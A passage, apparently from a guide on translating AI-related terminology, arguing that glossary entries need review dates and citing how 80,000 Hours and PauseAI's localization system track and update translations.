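The entry also needs a review date, because usage will change and a term becomes harder to replace as more texts adopt it. 80,000 Hours' *Translations of our content* dates many of its translations and notes when some were updated, which helps readers spot old ones. PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, has a system that could make corrections quick. According to its *Localization (L10n) Developer Guide*, the system stores every machine translation with its history, lets staff preview new versions, and can retranslate selected pages on request. With a similar system, if the Polish group changed its mind in December 2027, it could replace the old term on the pages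 that use it within a day, although people who had already learnt that term would take longer to change.
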